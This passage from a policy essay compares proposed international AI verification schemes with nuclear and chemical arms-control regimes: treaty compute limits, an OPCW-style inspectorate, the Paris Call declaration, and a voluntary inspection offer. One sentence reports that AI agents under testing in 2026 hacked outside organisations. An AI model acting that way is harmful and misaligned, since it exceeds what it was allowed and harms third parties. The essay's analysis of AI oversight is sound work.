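*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go much further, because it aims to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models released by late 2025 had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations.

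Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored facility. At the speed and rate of use in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit would therefore be much better at preventing banned runs than at catching smaller runs that needed approval.

National police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, and the United States and China could each verify compliance independently instead of relying on a neutral agency. The limits on training would apply to both countries, unlike the NPT, which allows the nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons. But the small council would give the two countries more power than other members. The draft also allows the coalition to disrupt dangerous projects if sanctions fail.

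The drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under it. These are strong objections to signing it now. The draft is more useful for showing how intrusive an agreement would have to be to stop dangerous training rather than just learn about it.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a fairer model than the NPT in one respect. It requires every member to give up chemical weapons, so it has no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Each government names a national authority, which collects declarations from private chemical companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants in the United States as well as in Germany and Japan.

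Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend a new AI inspectorate structured like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. They also identify several weaknesses in the comparison, including that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

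That contrast is a little too sharp, because the convention also covers chemicals with ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can also be made into mustard gas. But inspectors can identify thiodiglycol in a laboratory, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge what a model can do, and experts may disagree about how to test that.

Recruitment could be harder still. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. An AI agency that copied this rule would lose inspectors it had trained to the companies it inspected.

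The convention's strongest power is the challenge inspection, which a member can request at another member's site. An inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). But Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments avoid requesting inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. This could work only if false alarms were rare.

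Equal obligations do not guarantee equal enforcement either. Wasil describes how the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

### Companies that signed for themselves

In nuclear safeguards, the government signs the agreement and the company has to comply. Companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, alongside heads of government. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Early reports listed six governments and ten companies. The declaration is still open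 to new signatories, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, so the declaration covers work that may fall outside the AI Act. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promised to share information about serious incidents.

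The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although several of its leading developers did. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises to foreign governments that their own government does not answer for. If either company broke its promises, France could not complain to a body like the IAEA Board, and no government would be obliged to correct the company. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. It also covers criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

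Having companies sign directly still has some advantages. A company can promise within weeks things that its government has not yet legislated for, and employees and customers can hold it to a public promise. But the text itself relies on safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and on those authorities' oversight. Governments would need to turn companies' promises into duties that outsiders could check.

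### A voluntary offer for AI

A government unwilling to accept a full AI treaty could copy the American nuclear offer. The terms might look like this:

| Part of the offer | How it could work for AI |
|---|---|
| List | Commercial data centres with at least 10,000 advanced AI chips, and the companies that train models there |
| Exclusions | Sites and work of direct national security significance |
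| Full selection | The agency chooses a few sites, counts their chips and re-runs samples of declared training |
| Lighter selection | The company reports its chips and chip-hours but receives no routine visits |
| Changes | The government may remove a site from the list after notifying the agency |

In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law that binds the selected companies and includes a warrant procedure like the one for the Additional Protocol.

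One purpose could be commercial fairness, as it was in 1967. If Japan and European countries let inspectors into their developers' data centres, those companies would want their American competitors to accept the same risk of espionage. Resentment of American advantages already exists. Bernabei and colleagues report that a French government commission said Biden's order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad.

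An offer could also support narrower promises. A government might invite inspectors to confirm that one large data centre runs existing models and trains no new ones, or that a company sells the same model that an independent institute tested. Inspectors would get practice on real equipment, and companies could find out whether the checks leaked anything valuable.

An arrangement that let a government choose which data centres to list for inspection would tell other countries very little about its most advanced AI. Suppose a country has 40 large data centres with 100,000 chips each. Its government lists 39 of them, and the agency fully inspects three. The inspectors would cover 300,000 of the country's 4 million chips, or 7.5%. Even if they inspected all 39, the unlisted site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations every 29 days, or about 12 a year.

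If the offer covered only models on sale, unreleased models would create a similar gap at the listed sites. The agents that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were undergoing tests, and under such an offer inspectors would have had no right to ask about that work.

The US offer to accept IAEA safeguards could be weak because the country openly had nuclear weapons. In AI, the countries best placed to make a similar offer are also the ones whose secret work would worry others most, so an offer that excluded that work would not address the main concern.

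A government could strengthen the offer by letting the agency count the chips at excluded sites without learning what the chips were used for. It could also agree to keep no more than 10,000 chips across all such sites, so that a secret run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days instead of 29. Military planners would probably resist both conditions, and a government that accepted them would be offering something close to a treaty.

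### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield answers three common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": governments do not agree on the danger, software is intangible, and the IAEA has itself failed. A stronger criticism concerns who would be inspected. The IAEA inspects most thoroughly in countries that have already promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency modeled on it would inspect countries with few advanced chips but let the United States and China decide what to show it.

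The comparison also depends on a bargain. Under the NPT, countries got something in return for accepting inspections, and AI has no such arrangement. Wasil notes that the bombs used in the Second World War had made the nuclear danger plain, while experts still disagree about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Belfield saw a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the main powers that advanced AI could threaten national security. But agreement about a threat does not mean governments will accept inspectors, and four months later Trump revoked the American reporting rules that Belfield's plan partly relied on.

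Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide independent evidence about the danger, so governments do not need to agree on everything first. This reasonably supports starting with shared tests, but it gives less reason to think the results will persuade a government that believes it is winning a race.

Belfield concedes that finished models are intangible software, but argues that training them takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which inspectors can monitor. The distinction is sound, but it means an agency could do much more about the next large training run than about a model someone has already copied.

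Time is also a problem. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to Eisenhower's speech. Negotiating the IAEA's statute and bringing it into force took four more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so 11 years would cover five to 22 cycles. But governments agreed on INFCIRC/153 within ten months once the NPT had given them a reason to. They could save time by building national systems and testing inspection methods before they agree on a treaty.

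IAEA inspectors have provided useful evidence in many countries, including Iran, so the claim that the agency has failed is too broad. But enforcement depends on the major powers, as Wasil points out, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. An AI agency would have the same weakness, which would become apparent sooner if its first serious dispute involved the United States or China. Wasil still thinks a temporary agreement could be worthwhile, because it might give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI.

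The best reply to the criticism about who would face inspection is the precedent of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah that belonged to Hercules, a private company. Rival powers can therefore accept inspectors at their own most sensitive factories, including private ones, if both sides face the same checks. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because someone could carry an AI model out of the building on a portable drive, which is much harder to spot than a missile.
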